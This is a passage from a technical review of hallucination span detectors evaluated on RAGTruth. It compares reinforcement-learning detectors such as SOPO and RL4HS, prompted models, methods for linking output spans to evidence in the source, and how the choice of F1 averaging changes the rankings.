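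Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to compare claims systematically with the data, and they call its reasoning genuine and faithful. That is hard to accept given the text of the reasoning, which describes the catering claim as inconsistent and attributes it to a possible typing error or misinterpretation, but never mentions that the record has no entry for catering. It also treats the restaurant's "cozy atmosphere" as supported by the data, though nothing in the record or the reviews describes the restaurant as cozy. The model flagged the right phrase, but its reasoning gives a reader almost no help in checking it.

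Another of their examples is more convincing. The retrieved passages explain when to fertilise warm-season grass, and the answer adds that cool-season grass needs fertiliser in the fall. In its reasoning, the detector identifies this detail as missing from the passages, and it marks only that clause.

The trained model also makes mistakes in its reasoning. Su and colleagues report that it commonly makes errors when converting between 24-hour and 12-hour times. This could matter a good deal in data-to-text, because RAGTruth records give opening hours in 24-hour format and a description may use either format.

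A reward based only on the final list of unsupported phrases can't directly correct flawed reasoning. A response that lists the right phrase for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that finds the relevant line in the source, and a response with one mistake in an otherwise careful comparison may get no reward.

### Hints that withhold the answer

SOPO, by Dong and colleagues, adds comments on the reasoning during training. They argue that a low F1 score alone doesn't show whether the judgement was wrong, the list was incomplete or the boundaries were badly placed. The model also learns nothing from hard examples where every response scores zero, because GRPO has no better response to reinforce.

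The detector in training, called the student, is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues first trained it on 5,090 examples with reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Flash, selecting the responses whose lists best matched the human labels. They then used another 10,000 examples for reinforcement learning, with a larger Qwen3 model as a teacher. Training on each example works as follows:

1. The student writes its reasoning and a list of hallucinated phrases.
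2. The training program calculates span-F1. If the score is above 0.6, the exchange ends. Dong and colleagues don't demand a perfect score because the human labels contain errors.
3. If the score is lower, the teacher gives feedback with a probability of 0.6. Leaving some failures without feedback is meant to stop the student from depending on it.
4. The teacher sees the correct list but has instructions not to reveal it. It points out the first faulty step in the student's reasoning and asks a question about the source.
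5. The student tries again, for up to six turns in total.

For the ultrasound answer, a teacher might comment that the student checked whether the numbers 20 and 32 appear in the passage, but not what the passage says about them. The teacher could then ask which weeks the passage recommends for the best pictures. The student would still have to find the conflict and decide which words to list.

A student could exploit this arrangement by giving a poor first answer and waiting for a hint. To prevent that, Dong and colleagues average the scores from all *k* turns and then apply a penalty of 0.2 for each turn after the first:

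*R* = (1 − 0.2 × (*k* − 1)) × (1/*k*) × Σₜ *r*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the score at turn *t*. A student that scores 0.4, receives a hint and then scores 0.9 has an average of 0.65, which the penalty reduces to 0.52. A student that scores 0.65 on the first attempt keeps 0.65. A student that uses all six turns gets 0, however good its last answer is.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not cancel this penalty, because responses in the same group can use different numbers of turns and so have no common factor.

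Dong and colleagues object to CAPO because it scales advantages after normalisation, which can move a group's average advantage away from zero and make training unstable. The objection doesn't seem to apply to the correction as Su and colleagues describe it, because every response to a faithful output gets the same factor of 0.5 and the average stays at zero, as in the worked example above. It is stronger against factors that differ between responses, and Dong and colleagues reported instability when they applied SOPO's own penalty after normalisation.

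At test time, the detector runs alone and generates one answer. SOPO had a pooled span-F1 of 63.3 on RAGTruth, with a precision of 67.3 and a recall of 59.8. Over ten runs on the test set, its mean F1 was 3.6 points higher than CAPO's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 5.8 points. This interval covers variation between test runs and between test examples, but not between training runs, which Dong and colleagues selected by span-F1, so repeating the training could give a somewhat different gap.

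The teacher increased training computation by 19%. The extra computation doesn't explain the gain, since a version of SOPO stopped at roughly GRPO's computing budget still averaged 63.0. SOPO also wrote shorter responses than the GRPO detector, averaging 751 tokens instead of 1,250, and took about half as long per example.

Dong and colleagues tested which parts of the feedback matter by training the same student with different kinds:

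| Feedback during training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the faulty step and a question | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| Question only | 68.3 | 57.2 | 62.3 |
| Comment and guidance that may reveal the answer | 64.4 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| Short instruction, such as to check the numbers again | 64.4 | 57.6 | 60.8 |
| No teacher (GRPO) | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Comment only | 64.6 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

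The question accounts for most of the improvement, since a comment without a question did slightly worse than no teacher. Letting the teacher reveal the answer raised rewards early in training but lowered the test score, perhaps because the student could repeat what it was told instead of learning to find the error.

Dong and colleagues argue that the comment is essential for very short spans that involve a logical error. For one group of such cases, the full method had an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for questions alone and 0.31 for GRPO. This group covers only half a percent of the range of span lengths, so it would contain about 14 outputs even if all 2,700 test outputs had a span to rank.

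The teacher doesn't have to be much larger than the student. F1 was still 62.2 with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The choice of student mattered more. SOPO improved on GRPO by 3.1 points with the 4-billion-parameter student, 1.9 points with a smaller one and only 0.4 points with an older 8-billion-parameter model. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to the older model's weaker reasoning, but this explanation is incomplete because its GRPO score was 60.6, slightly above that of the 4-billion-parameter model.

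Dong and colleagues had the same large teacher write explanations for the correct lists and trained the student to reproduce them. The student's F1 averaged 50.1, more than 13 points below SOPO. Because the explanations started from a known answer, they may have taught the student to justify errors already identified rather than to find them.

### Prompted models

Niu and colleagues tested prompted models in 2024, and Su and colleagues tested newer ones in October 2025. The table gives their results on RAGTruth, pooled across tasks. Dong and colleagues calculated the pooled figures for the 2025 tests.

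| Prompted model | Year of results | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2024 | 7.8 | 35.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2024 | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 32.8 | 67.7 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |

GPT-5 found more of the hallucinated text than SOPO or any of the others, but less than a third of what it marked matched the human labels. Despite its higher recall, it scored 9 points below the older o3 by this measure. The small Qwen3 model that became SOPO's student scored 43.6 before any training on the task. Some prompted models have low recall instead. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, had an average precision of 53.3 but a recall of only 9.0.

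Dong and colleagues' 2026 comparison reuses the 2025 scores for GPT-5 and o3 and includes no newer proprietary model. Stronger models have come out since, so these results, including SOPO's 20-point lead over GPT-5, don't show how well prompting can work in late 2026.

The instructions may also have put the prompted models at a disadvantage. Su and colleagues asked them whether the text contained hallucinations, but didn't define the term or explain how much text to mark. They also didn't mention RAGTruth's rule that an empty field means "unknown". Trained detectors can learn these conventions from thousands of examples, while GPT-5 had to guess them. Kasner and colleagues' tests of prompts without guidelines suggest that these omissions matter.

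### Could GPT-5 have been right?

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. For every 100 characters in the human labels, GPT-5 marked about 232, of which 71 matched and 161 didn't. In their re-annotation, Yu and colleagues found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases. They counted cases rather than characters, but if the hallucinated text grew in the same proportion, the new labels would cover 168 characters for every 100 in the original.

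If GPT-5 had found the 68 additional characters at the same rate as the original ones, about 48 of the 161 characters counted as false alarms would be correct. Its precision would rise from 31% to 52% and its F1 from 43 to 60. Missing labels could therefore explain a large part of the low precision. But even if GPT-5 had found all 68, its precision would be 60%, and the other 40% of the text it marked would still be outside the corrected labels.

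The same assumption makes SOPO's lead less certain. SOPO marked only about 89 characters for every 100 in the original labels, so it could have found at most 29 of the 68 characters that the corrected labels add. Its F1 against the corrected labels would be between 47 and 69, depending on how many of its apparent false alarms were real errors. GPT-5 could match or beat it, and only a test of both detectors on the corrected labels would show which is better.

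Human checks of another prompted model suggest that over-flagging is a real problem too. *LEMON* (2026) extended RAGTruth to outputs from three more models, using Qwen2.5-32B with RAGTruth's original prompt to label the spans. When the researchers checked a sample of these labels against the sources, a clear majority of the flagged spans were genuine hallucinations and clear misses were rare. The most common mistake was flagging supported text, especially in question answering and data-to-text. Because the check used the sources, gaps in RAGTruth's labels can't explain these false alarms. But the results come from a different model, so they don't show what share of GPT-5's false alarms were real errors.

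Quoting too much text around a real error lowers precision as well, as GPT-5-mini sometimes did in Huang and Lane's comparison.

The task is still hard with more complete labels. Yu and colleagues' detector splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each one against the source. It scored a span-F1 of 47.5 on their re-annotated test set.

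## Linking output spans to evidence in the source

A marked span shows a reader which words to doubt, but the reader still has to search the source to confirm or correct the error. In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the reading involved, using news summaries that people had linked to their sources by hand. To check one fact, a reader has to read about 4,680 characters if a system points to whole documents, 279 if it points to sentences and 128 if it points to the exact phrases.

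Such links can also help people notice errors. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave 20 participants medical notes with GPT-4 summaries and asked about hallucinated details in the summaries. With ordinary summaries, participants answered 12.5% of these questions correctly. When they could hover over a phrase to highlight the matching passage in the note, they answered 70% correctly, although the display didn't label any phrase as an error.

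### The evidence each kind of text needs

An evidence alignment links an output token or span to the part of the source that supports or contradicts it. The right target depends on the kind of text:

| Output text | Evidence a reader needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The supporting passage | "found in her home" links to "located during the search" |
| Conflict | The contradicted passage | "twenty or more employees" links to "four to fifteen employees" |
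| Baseless information | None | "free parking" has no link |

The source passage that most closely matches an output span may not be the right evidence for checking it. In RAGTruth's ultrasound answer, linking "20 and 32 weeks" to the same numbers in the source would make the error look correct. To see the error, the reader needs the line that gives 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures.

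A detector should be able to return no link for baseless information, since a link to vaguely related text would send the reader to the wrong passage. But a missing link may mean either that the phrase is invented or that the linking model failed to find its support. Doctors who reviewed 159 links by Kambhamettu and colleagues judged 129 fully correct, 18 slightly different in meaning from the source and 12 wrong.

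People also find this kind of linking difficult. Bao and colleagues encouraged FaithBench's annotators to link each marked span to any related text in the passage. Searching for the same words often failed because modern models paraphrase heavily, so the team built a tool that highlighted passage sentences with similar meanings. Researchers can't use RAGTruth to score evidence alignments automatically because it has no such links.

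### Predicting hidden words from the source

Yamada and Arase built a detector that checks each output word for hallucination and finds its evidence in the source in the same step. They assume that a model can usually recover a hidden word from the source if the word is faithful, but not if it is hallucinated. The detector searches the source for the token whose vector best fits the gap, instead of choosing a word from its vocabulary as an ordinary masked language model does.

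Training works as follows:

1. Semantic role labelling splits the output into short phrases, such as "Keonna Thomas", "was charged", "with attempting", "to travel" and "to Syria".
2. The training program hides some phrases, covering about 15% of the output's tokens. It replaces each phrase with two mask tokens, however long the phrase is.
3. An encoder with 0.4 billion parameters processes the source and the masked output together and produces a vector for every token.
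4. The program compares the first mask with possible starting tokens in the source and the second mask with possible end tokens.

If *m*ₛ and *m*ₑ are the vectors of the two masks, and *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are the vectors of source tokens *i* and *j*, the confidence that output phrase *s* matches the source text from *i* to *j* is

*c*(*s*, *i*, *j*) = sim(*m*ₛ, *d*ᵢ) + sim(*m*ₑ, *d*ⱼ), with *i* ≤ *j*

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, so the highest possible confidence is 2. The pair of positions with the highest confidence, *c*ₘₐₓ, becomes the evidence for the phrase.

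The loss has a separate margin for each kind of phrase:

loss for a hallucinated phrase = max(0, *c*ₘₐₓ − 0.8)

loss for a faithful phrase = max(0, 1.4 − *c*ₘₐₓ)

Training therefore pushes the confidence of hallucinated phrases below 0.8 and that of faithful ones above 1.4, after which they have no loss. At a confidence of 1.1, either kind of phrase has a loss of 0.3. The loss is doubled for phrases on the wrong side of both margins, so a hallucinated phrase at 1.5 has a loss of 1.4 instead of 0.7. The final loss is the average over all the masked phrases.

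This training depends on human hallucination labels. It used 13,269 hallucinated phrases and 35,578 faithful ones, and a phrase counted as hallucinated if it contained even one marked character. Only the alignments are unsupervised, so nobody has to annotate which source tokens are the right evidence. Using the method on a new kind of text could still require new span labels.

At test time, the detector masks one output token at a time and flags the token if its highest confidence is below 0.68. With one mask, the confidence seems to be a single similarity, since the published values for individual words range from 0.47 to 0.79 and the threshold is close to half of 1.4. A word counts as hallucinated only if the detector flags all of its tokens. Masking single tokens gives finer links than masking whole phrases would, but this training used only pairs of masks, and Yamada and Arase don't test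 whether the mismatch affects the detector's accuracy.

### Detection results

The table compares four detectors at the character level on RAGTruth's question-answering and summarisation outputs. Yamada and Arase left out data-to-text because its input isn't ordinary prose.

| Detector | Questions: precision | Questions: recall | Questions: F1 | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall | Summaries: F1 |
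|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | 40.9 | 82.7 | 54.8 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 40.3 |
| LettuceDetect | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to list spans | 45.0 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 64.1 | 37.9 | 47.6 |
| Optimal-transport alignment | 8.9 | 45.3 | 14.9 | 4.5 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

LettuceDetect, a token classifier, uses the same encoder, so model size doesn't explain its lead of 9.6 points on questions and 4.3 on summaries. Its scores are identical to those Kovács and Recski published, which suggests it had also trained on data-to-text outputs, so part of its lead could come from extra data.

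Masked prediction had the highest recall on both tasks, which Yamada and Arase present as an advantage when missing a hallucination has serious consequences. The advantage is real on questions, although about three fifths of the text it flagged there was outside the human labels. On summaries, its recall was only 0.1 points higher than Llama's.

Recall differs greatly between types of hallucination:

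| Type | Questions | Summaries | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless information | 87.6 | 50.1 | 75.8 |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2 | 37.7 | 82.9 |
| Evident conflict | 14.0 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Subtle conflict | No cases | 18.3 | 18.3 |

Conflicts make up 34% of the hallucinated characters in summaries but only 7% in answers, which helps explain why the detector's recall was so much lower on summaries. If it had found each type of hallucination as often in summaries as in answers, its recall on summaries would have been about 63% instead of 38%. The different mix of types accounts for the remaining gap of about 20 points between summaries and answers. Most of the shortfall is therefore due to the detector finding baseless information less often in summaries than in answers.

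### A human check of the links

One author assessed the links for 700 content words from 70 outputs. A word scored 3 if its link went to the exact evidence, 2 if it went to the right sentence or another relevant one, 1 if it went to irrelevant text, and 0 if the detector had misclassified the word as faithful or hallucinated. The table shows the results for each word's best match.

| Result | Faithful words | Baseless words | Conflict words |
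|---|---|---|---|
| Score 3 | 188 | 40 | 2 |
| Score 2 | 267 | 0 | 3 |
| Score 1 | 59 | 19 | 4 |
| Score 0 | 74 | 12 | 32 |
| All words judged | 588 | 71 | 41 |
| Average score | 1.97 | 1.96 | 0.39 |

The link led at least to a relevant sentence for 77% of the faithful words, which would save a reader some searching, but only 32% of the links went to the exact evidence.

The average for baseless words is harder to interpret. The detector can't return "no evidence", so when the source had nothing relevant, a link to a comma or a word like "the" scored 3. It also doesn't classify flagged words as baseless or conflicting, so a reader can't tell whether a link leads to a contradiction or to an arbitrary token.

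The detector missed 32 of the 41 words in conflicts, where a link would be most useful. Those words scored 0 even if their links were right, so the links may be better than their average score. But only one judge scored the links, so agreement could not be measured, and the sample excluded sources longer than 3,000 characters, where links would save the most reading.

### Why similarity misses conflicts

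One summary in RAGTruth describes a pharmacists' association that "has urged laws prohibiting pharmacists from participating" in executions. According to the article, the association opposes laws that require or prohibit participation. The detector correctly linked "urged" to "oppose" as evidence, but it classified "urged" as faithful with a confidence of 0.787, higher than for any of the three faithful words that Yamada and Arase give as examples.

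They attribute the mistake to the similar wording around the two verbs and propose a more complex, non-linear way of calculating confidence. The masking seems to be a more basic problem. When the detector hides "urged", the encoder receives a gap between "has" and "laws", and "oppose" fits that gap well. The detector never compares "oppose" with the hidden word. If the summary had correctly used "opposed", the encoder would have received the same input and given the same score, assuming both verbs are single tokens.

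The confidence therefore measures whether the source contains something that fits the gap, not whether the output fills it with the right word. The detector catches much baseless information this way, because the source often has nothing that fits. It catches a conflict only when the surrounding words also fail to match. For example, one answer wrongly said that a disability law applies to employers with "twenty or more employees". The detector linked "twenty" to "four" with a confidence of only 0.471 and flagged it.

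A second step could address this problem by putting the hidden word back and using an entailment model to check whether the linked passage supports the sentence. A more complex formula wouldn't solve it if the formula still used only the masked text.

The method is also slow because, unlike LettuceDetect, it needs a separate pass through the encoder for every output token. If the source and a 200-token answer total 1,000 tokens, the encoder has to process 200,000 tokens. By a rough count of parameters times tokens, that is ten times the computation an 8-billion-parameter model needs to read the same text once. Yamada and Arase call their encoder considerably more efficient than large generative detectors, but that may not hold for long outputs.

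### Word alignment by optimal transport

A word aligner can look for evidence without hiding any words. Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, match the words of two sentences by treating alignment as a problem of moving weight. Each word has some weight, and moving weight between words with similar vectors costs little. The aligner looks for the cheapest plan:

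minimise Σᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ

*C*ᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between word *i* in one sentence and word *j* in the other, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight moved between them. Balanced transport has to move all the weight, so every word is linked to another even if nothing matches. Unbalanced transport replaces this rule with a penalty, so some words can keep most of their weight. A threshold then removes weak links, and a word with no links left is unaligned.

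The choice between balanced and unbalanced transport matters when two sentences share little content. In a set of sentence pairs where 64% of the words had no counterpart in the other sentence, balanced transport had an F1 of 20.6 and unbalanced transport had 90.2.

Yamada and Arase applied the unbalanced version to RAGTruth and treated unaligned output words as hallucinated. Its F1 was 14.9 on questions and 7.9 on summaries, only slightly better than the 10.2 and 5.6 from marking everything. They suggest that the aligner, which was designed for pairs of sentences, doesn't work well when the source is much longer than the output. They also used hallucination labels only to tune two settings, so the comparison doesn't show how well an aligner trained on them would do.

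The aligner was better than masked prediction at pointing to evidence. In the human check, it wrongly left 185 of the 588 faithful words unaligned, but 63% of its links for the other 403 went to the exact evidence. Masked prediction correctly classified 514 words as faithful and linked 37% of them to the exact evidence. The aligner may have linked mainly the easy words, such as exact repetitions. Still, the result suggests that one model could detect errors while another supplies the links.

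### Checking entities against evidence

Another approach uses separate signals for support and conflict. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extract names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and find the most relevant stretch of the retrieved text for each. They then calculate three alignment scores:

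- **Identity** measures whether the same words appear in the evidence, allowing for small differences.
- **Semantic** alignment is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the phrase and the evidence.
- **Consistency** is the number of values that the phrase and the evidence share, divided by the number of different values in either.

A weighted sum of these scores measures support. Consistency gets half the weight for numbers and a tenth for names. Simple patterns detect clashes in dates, numbers and relations, and any clash lowers the score. A wrong year can therefore count as a conflict even when the surrounding text is very similar, whereas masked prediction cannot detect such a conflict.

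Jia and colleagues also try to expose accidental matches by repeating the support calculation after small changes, such as removing punctuation or leaving out the strongest piece of evidence, and keeping the lowest result. Without this test, their average AUC with Llama 2 13B fell from 87.6 to 82.0, a larger drop than removing any of the alignment scores caused. But leaving out the strongest evidence could also penalise a true fact that the source mentions only once.

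These scores are used only to create training data. The final detector is a language model that copies the answer and puts tags around unsupported entities, so the reader gets no links to the source. The main results are for whole answers. On RAGTruth, the version based on Llama 2 13B had an AUC of 87.9 for whole answers and 78.3 for individual entities.

Checking entities can lead a detector to tag the wrong words, as one of their examples shows. The source gives a height of 7,823 metres for the mountain Khunyang Chhish and 7,821 metres for Masherbrum, but according to the answer, Masherbrum is taller. The detector tags "Masherbrum" and "7821 m", although that height is correct. The error is in "taller", which isn't an entity, and a reader needs both heights to see it.

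### Using language models to find evidence

Language models can also search for evidence directly. In *GenAudit*, Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024) trained one to list the source sentences that support a claim and then rewrite the claim without its errors. In a human evaluation of summaries by eight models, GenAudit found 91% of the relevant evidence sentences but only 40% of the erroneous words, with 95% precision on both. Evidence may be easier to find than errors when a system only has to choose whole sentences and can learn from human-labelled links.

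However, the evidence labels in its training data support the corrected claim, so they don't always explain the error. In one training example, a claim dates the film *Blue Story* to 2018, and the corrected claim drops the date. The labelled evidence says that an actor appeared in the film "in the same year", but the sentence before it, which gives that year as 2019, isn't labelled as evidence.

When a reader selects a phrase in the output, the system by Hirsch and colleagues first rewrites it as a statement that makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". A prompted language model then quotes the parts of the source that support the statement.

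In an automatic check on long answers to questions, these quotations supported 65% of the rewritten statements, compared with 71% for the full documents. They reduced the text to read from about 4,600 content words to 38. Text selected by matching words on the similarity of a model's internal vectors supported only 18%. This is further evidence that similarity alone is a weak guide, although the version tested had no training for the task. The task is also defined as finding support, so it doesn't cover passages that contradict the selected phrase.

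### Table cells and computed totals

For the invented restaurant record with 40 dining room seats, 12 bar seats and an empty WiFi field, some sentences would need links to more than one cell:

| Sentence | Cells needed | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| It opens at 11:00 on Friday. | Friday hours | Copy |
| It closes later on Saturday than on Friday. | Friday hours and Saturday hours | Compare |
| It has 52 seats. | Dining room seats and bar seats | Add |
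| It has no WiFi. | The empty WiFi field | Apply the rule that a blank means "unknown" |

The last row is an exception to the rule that baseless information has no evidence, because a link to the empty field would show the reader why the claim is unsupported.

Masked prediction couldn't check the total. If it hid "52", the best match might be the cell with 40 or the cell with 12, and neither cell alone shows whether the sum is right. A wrong total of 62 would get the same score if "52" and "62" were each a single token. A useful alignment would have to identify both cells, record that they are added, and compare the sum with the output.

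*TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to select relevant columns and rows, break a question into smaller ones, and link each phrase of an answer to table cells. These include implicit cells, whose values don't appear in the answer. For example, a duration of 50 seconds needs links to the start and end times.

On questions about Wikipedia tables, 90% of the cells chosen by Anvekar and colleagues' method were correct, and it found 79% of the cells that human annotators had marked. On tables from airline reports, only 52% of the cells it chose were correct, but it found 95% of the marked cells. Anvekar and colleagues leave more complex reasoning, including aggregation, to future work. They also define the task as finding enough cells to derive the answer, which is impossible when the answer is a wrong total.

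Searching the table for a matching value is a poor way to link a number in the text to its source, because the same number can appear in many cells. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on basketball reports generated from game statistics, and a value search chose the right field only 35% to 46% of the time. In the paper's method, the model writes references to fields instead of values, and a program fills in the numbers. More than 99% of these references were correct.

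A reference can also contain a calculation, such as the sum of two fields. The program then computes the total and keeps the links to both inputs, as the seat count would need. This works only if the model writes references from the start or converts its text afterwards. It also doesn't check the words between the references, so a report could take both scores from the right cells and still name the wrong winner.

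## Scoring a detector on where it marks errors

A detector's published F1 depends partly on which unit researchers count, how they combine results from many outputs, and how they handle outputs that contain no errors. Changing these choices can reverse the ranking of two detectors even if their markings stay the same.

### One error under several rules

In RAGTruth's ultrasound answer, the annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", which is 58 of the instruction's 103 characters. The table compares a detector that marks only the 15 characters of "20 and 32 weeks" with one that marks the whole instruction.

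| Scoring rule | Marks "20 and 32 weeks" | Marks the full instruction |
|---|---|---|
| F1 by characters | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| F1 by words | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Exact match with the human span | 0 | 0 |
| Any overlap with the human span | 1 | 1 |
| F1 by characters if annotators had marked only "20 and 32 weeks" | 1.00 | 0.25 |

F1 favours the longer marking here, and there is a general reason for this. Suppose annotators marked *g* characters. A detector that leaves out *k* of them and marks nothing else falls short of a perfect score by

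*k* / (2*g* − *k*)

A detector that marks all *g* characters and *k* extra ones falls short by

*k* / (2*g* + *k*)

Marking extra characters always lowers the score less than leaving out the same number. Leaving out 43 characters of the ultrasound span lowers the score by 0.59, while adding 43 lowers it by only 0.27. A detector that has found an error but isn't sure of its boundaries therefore scores better by marking more text rather than less. That may suit a reader who will check the flagged text anyway. It would work much less well for a program that deletes flagged text, because the program would also remove the sound advice to schedule an appointment.

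The last row of the table shows how much the scores depend on the annotators' habits. If the annotators had marked as few words as possible, the short marking would have scored perfectly and the long one poorly. This matters for prompted detectors, which have to be told what to mark. Huang and Lane told GPT-5-mini to mark the shortest spans possible, but RAGTruth's annotators marked a whole phrase in this example. A detector that followed the prompt well could lose points for marking too few words.

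Sentence-level scoring avoids boundary problems because it ignores where in a sentence the error is. In one of Huang and Lane's examples, a machine-translated sentence from a patent, GPT-5-mini had a precision of 0.042 and a recall of 0.5. Those figures fit a case where the annotators marked two tokens, the detector marked 24, and only one token was in both sets. The token-level F1 was 0.08, but the sentence-level F1 was 1 because the only sentence did contain an error.

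### Three ways to combine outputs

For a single output, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2|*M* ∩ *G*| / (|*M*| + |*G*|)

where *M* and *G* are again the positions marked by the detector and by the annotators. There are three common ways to get from this to a score for a test set:

- Pooled F1 adds up the three counts over all outputs and applies the formula once. Niu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues report it.
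- Per-task-averaged F1 pools the counts within each task, then takes the plain mean of the task scores. Su and colleagues use it for their overall results.
- Per-example F1 applies the formula to every output separately and takes the mean. Huang and Lane use this one.

Per-example F1 needs an extra rule, because the formula gives 0/0 when a faithful output is left unmarked. Scoring such an output as 0 would penalise a correct result. Dropping all faithful outputs from the average would leave false alarms on them unpenalised. Scoring it as 1 avoids both problems, but a detector that never marks anything then gets a perfect score on every faithful output. If the detector marks anything in a faithful output, F1 is 0, whether it marked one word or the entire text.

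A test set might have three outputs: one with a 100-character error, one with a 10-character error, and one that is faithful. A detector that correctly marks nothing in the faithful output scores 1 on it.

| What the detector marks | Pooled F1 | Per-example F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The long error only | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| The short error only | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Both errors, plus 5 characters of the faithful output | 0.98 | 0.67 |
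| Nothing | 0 | 0.33 |

The first three detectors behave very differently but have the same per-example score. Their pooled scores differ, mostly according to how much of the long error each detector found, and the false alarm barely affects them. Pooling gives long errors more weight, so it may not suit someone who worries about short ones such as wrong doses. Someone who has to check every flagged output may prefer the per-example score, which drops by a third when a detector wrongly marks five characters.

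### Recalculating RL4HS's averages

RL4HS, Su and colleagues' detector trained by reinforcement learning, came with per-task averages, while most earlier results on RAGTruth were pooled. To compare them, Dong and colleagues worked backwards from the published precision and recall. If a task contains |*G*| hallucinated characters, then

matched characters = recall × |*G*|

marked characters = matched characters / precision

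Adding these up across the tasks gives a pooled score without rerunning the detector. The table shows both kinds of average. The per-task averages for LettuceDetect and SOPO were calculated for this report from their published task scores.

| Detector | Per-task average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| SOPO, 4B | 61.9 | 63.3 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| RL4HS, 7B | 55.9 | 56.9 |
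| o3, prompted | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 42.2 | 42.9 |

Most scores differ by less than a point between the per-task average and the pooled counts, but one pair of detectors changes order. The larger RL4HS model beats LettuceDetect by 2 points on the per-task average but loses to it by 0.6 points when the counts are pooled.

LettuceDetect is weak on summaries, where its F1 is only 44.6, and this lowers its per-task average more than its pooled score. Summaries make up a third of the per-task average but count for less in the pooled score because they contain less hallucinated text. Huang and Lane count an average of 3.6 hallucinated words per RAGTruth test summary, compared with 7.1 per answer and 7.2 per data-to-text output, so summaries supply only about a fifth of the hallucinated words.

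I wouldn't read much into the 0.6-point pooled lead.

The standard deviation of RL4HS's score was about one point on two of the three tasks, and a different sample of test outputs could easily change the order. The size of SOPO's lead also depends on the choice of average. Dong and colleagues report a lead of 4.4 points over LettuceDetect, which they name as the previous best. On the per-task average, the previous best is RL4HS, and SOPO leads it by about 3.5 points.

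Dong and colleagues argue that per-task averaging gives small tasks too much weight in the overall result. That is true if the goal is to measure performance on all the hallucinated text in RAGTruth. But the mix of tasks in RAGTruth is arbitrary. A newspaper that only summarises articles should use the summary score instead of either average.

Because Su and colleagues tested on 875 answers to questions instead of the official 900, Dong and colleagues also multiplied the amount of hallucinated text in that task by 875/900. This may have been unnecessary. The whole-output recall figures they list for the official test set, such as 76.9% and 68.8%, fit a total of 160 hallucinated answers, the same number as in the smaller set. If that total is right, the 25 missing answers are all faithful, and leaving them out removes no hallucinated text. The effect on the scores is tiny either way.

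### What a detector earns by marking nothing

On RAGTruth's summaries, the large LettuceDetect model has a pooled character-level F1 of 44.6%. SHAM-Bench, which counts tokens and scores each example separately, reports an F1 of 69.5% for the same model on the same task. The model's recall is 35.5% in the first test and 72% in the second.

Faithful outputs explain most of this difference. Huang and Lane don't say how they score a faithful output that a detector leaves unmarked, but their results imply that it counts as 1. On faithful outputs, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.13 when prompted without reasoning and 0.67 with it. Ordinary F1 can't rise above 0 on these outputs, so the higher scores must come from those the model correctly left unmarked. If so, it left 13% of them unmarked without reasoning and 67% with it.

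The per-example score then has two parts:

score = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of outputs that are faithful, *s* is the share of those that the detector leaves unmarked, and *h* is its mean F1 on the hallucinated outputs. A detector that never marks anything has *s* = 1 and *h* = 0, so it scores *c*. In RAGTruth's question-answering test set, 715 of the 875 outputs are faithful, so this detector would score 715/875 = 0.817, although its pooled F1 would be 0.

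For the other tasks, Su and colleagues' dataset table lists 696 of 900 summaries and 321 of 900 data-to-text outputs as faithful. The next table compares this baseline with some of SHAM-Bench's published scores.

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 0.817 | 0.773 | 0.357 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.654 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.833 | 0.695 | 0.614 |
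| GPT-5-mini, prompted with reasoning | 0.603 | 0.541 | 0.528 |
| OLMo 3 7B, prompted with reasoning and an optimised prompt | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.360 |

A detector that marks nothing scores more than 0.2 higher than GPT-5-mini on both questions and summaries, and it also outscores LettuceDetect on summaries. GPT-5-mini still found about two thirds of the hallucinated text in Su and colleagues' tests, but it also flags many faithful outputs and loses a full point for each one, however short the flagged phrase is.

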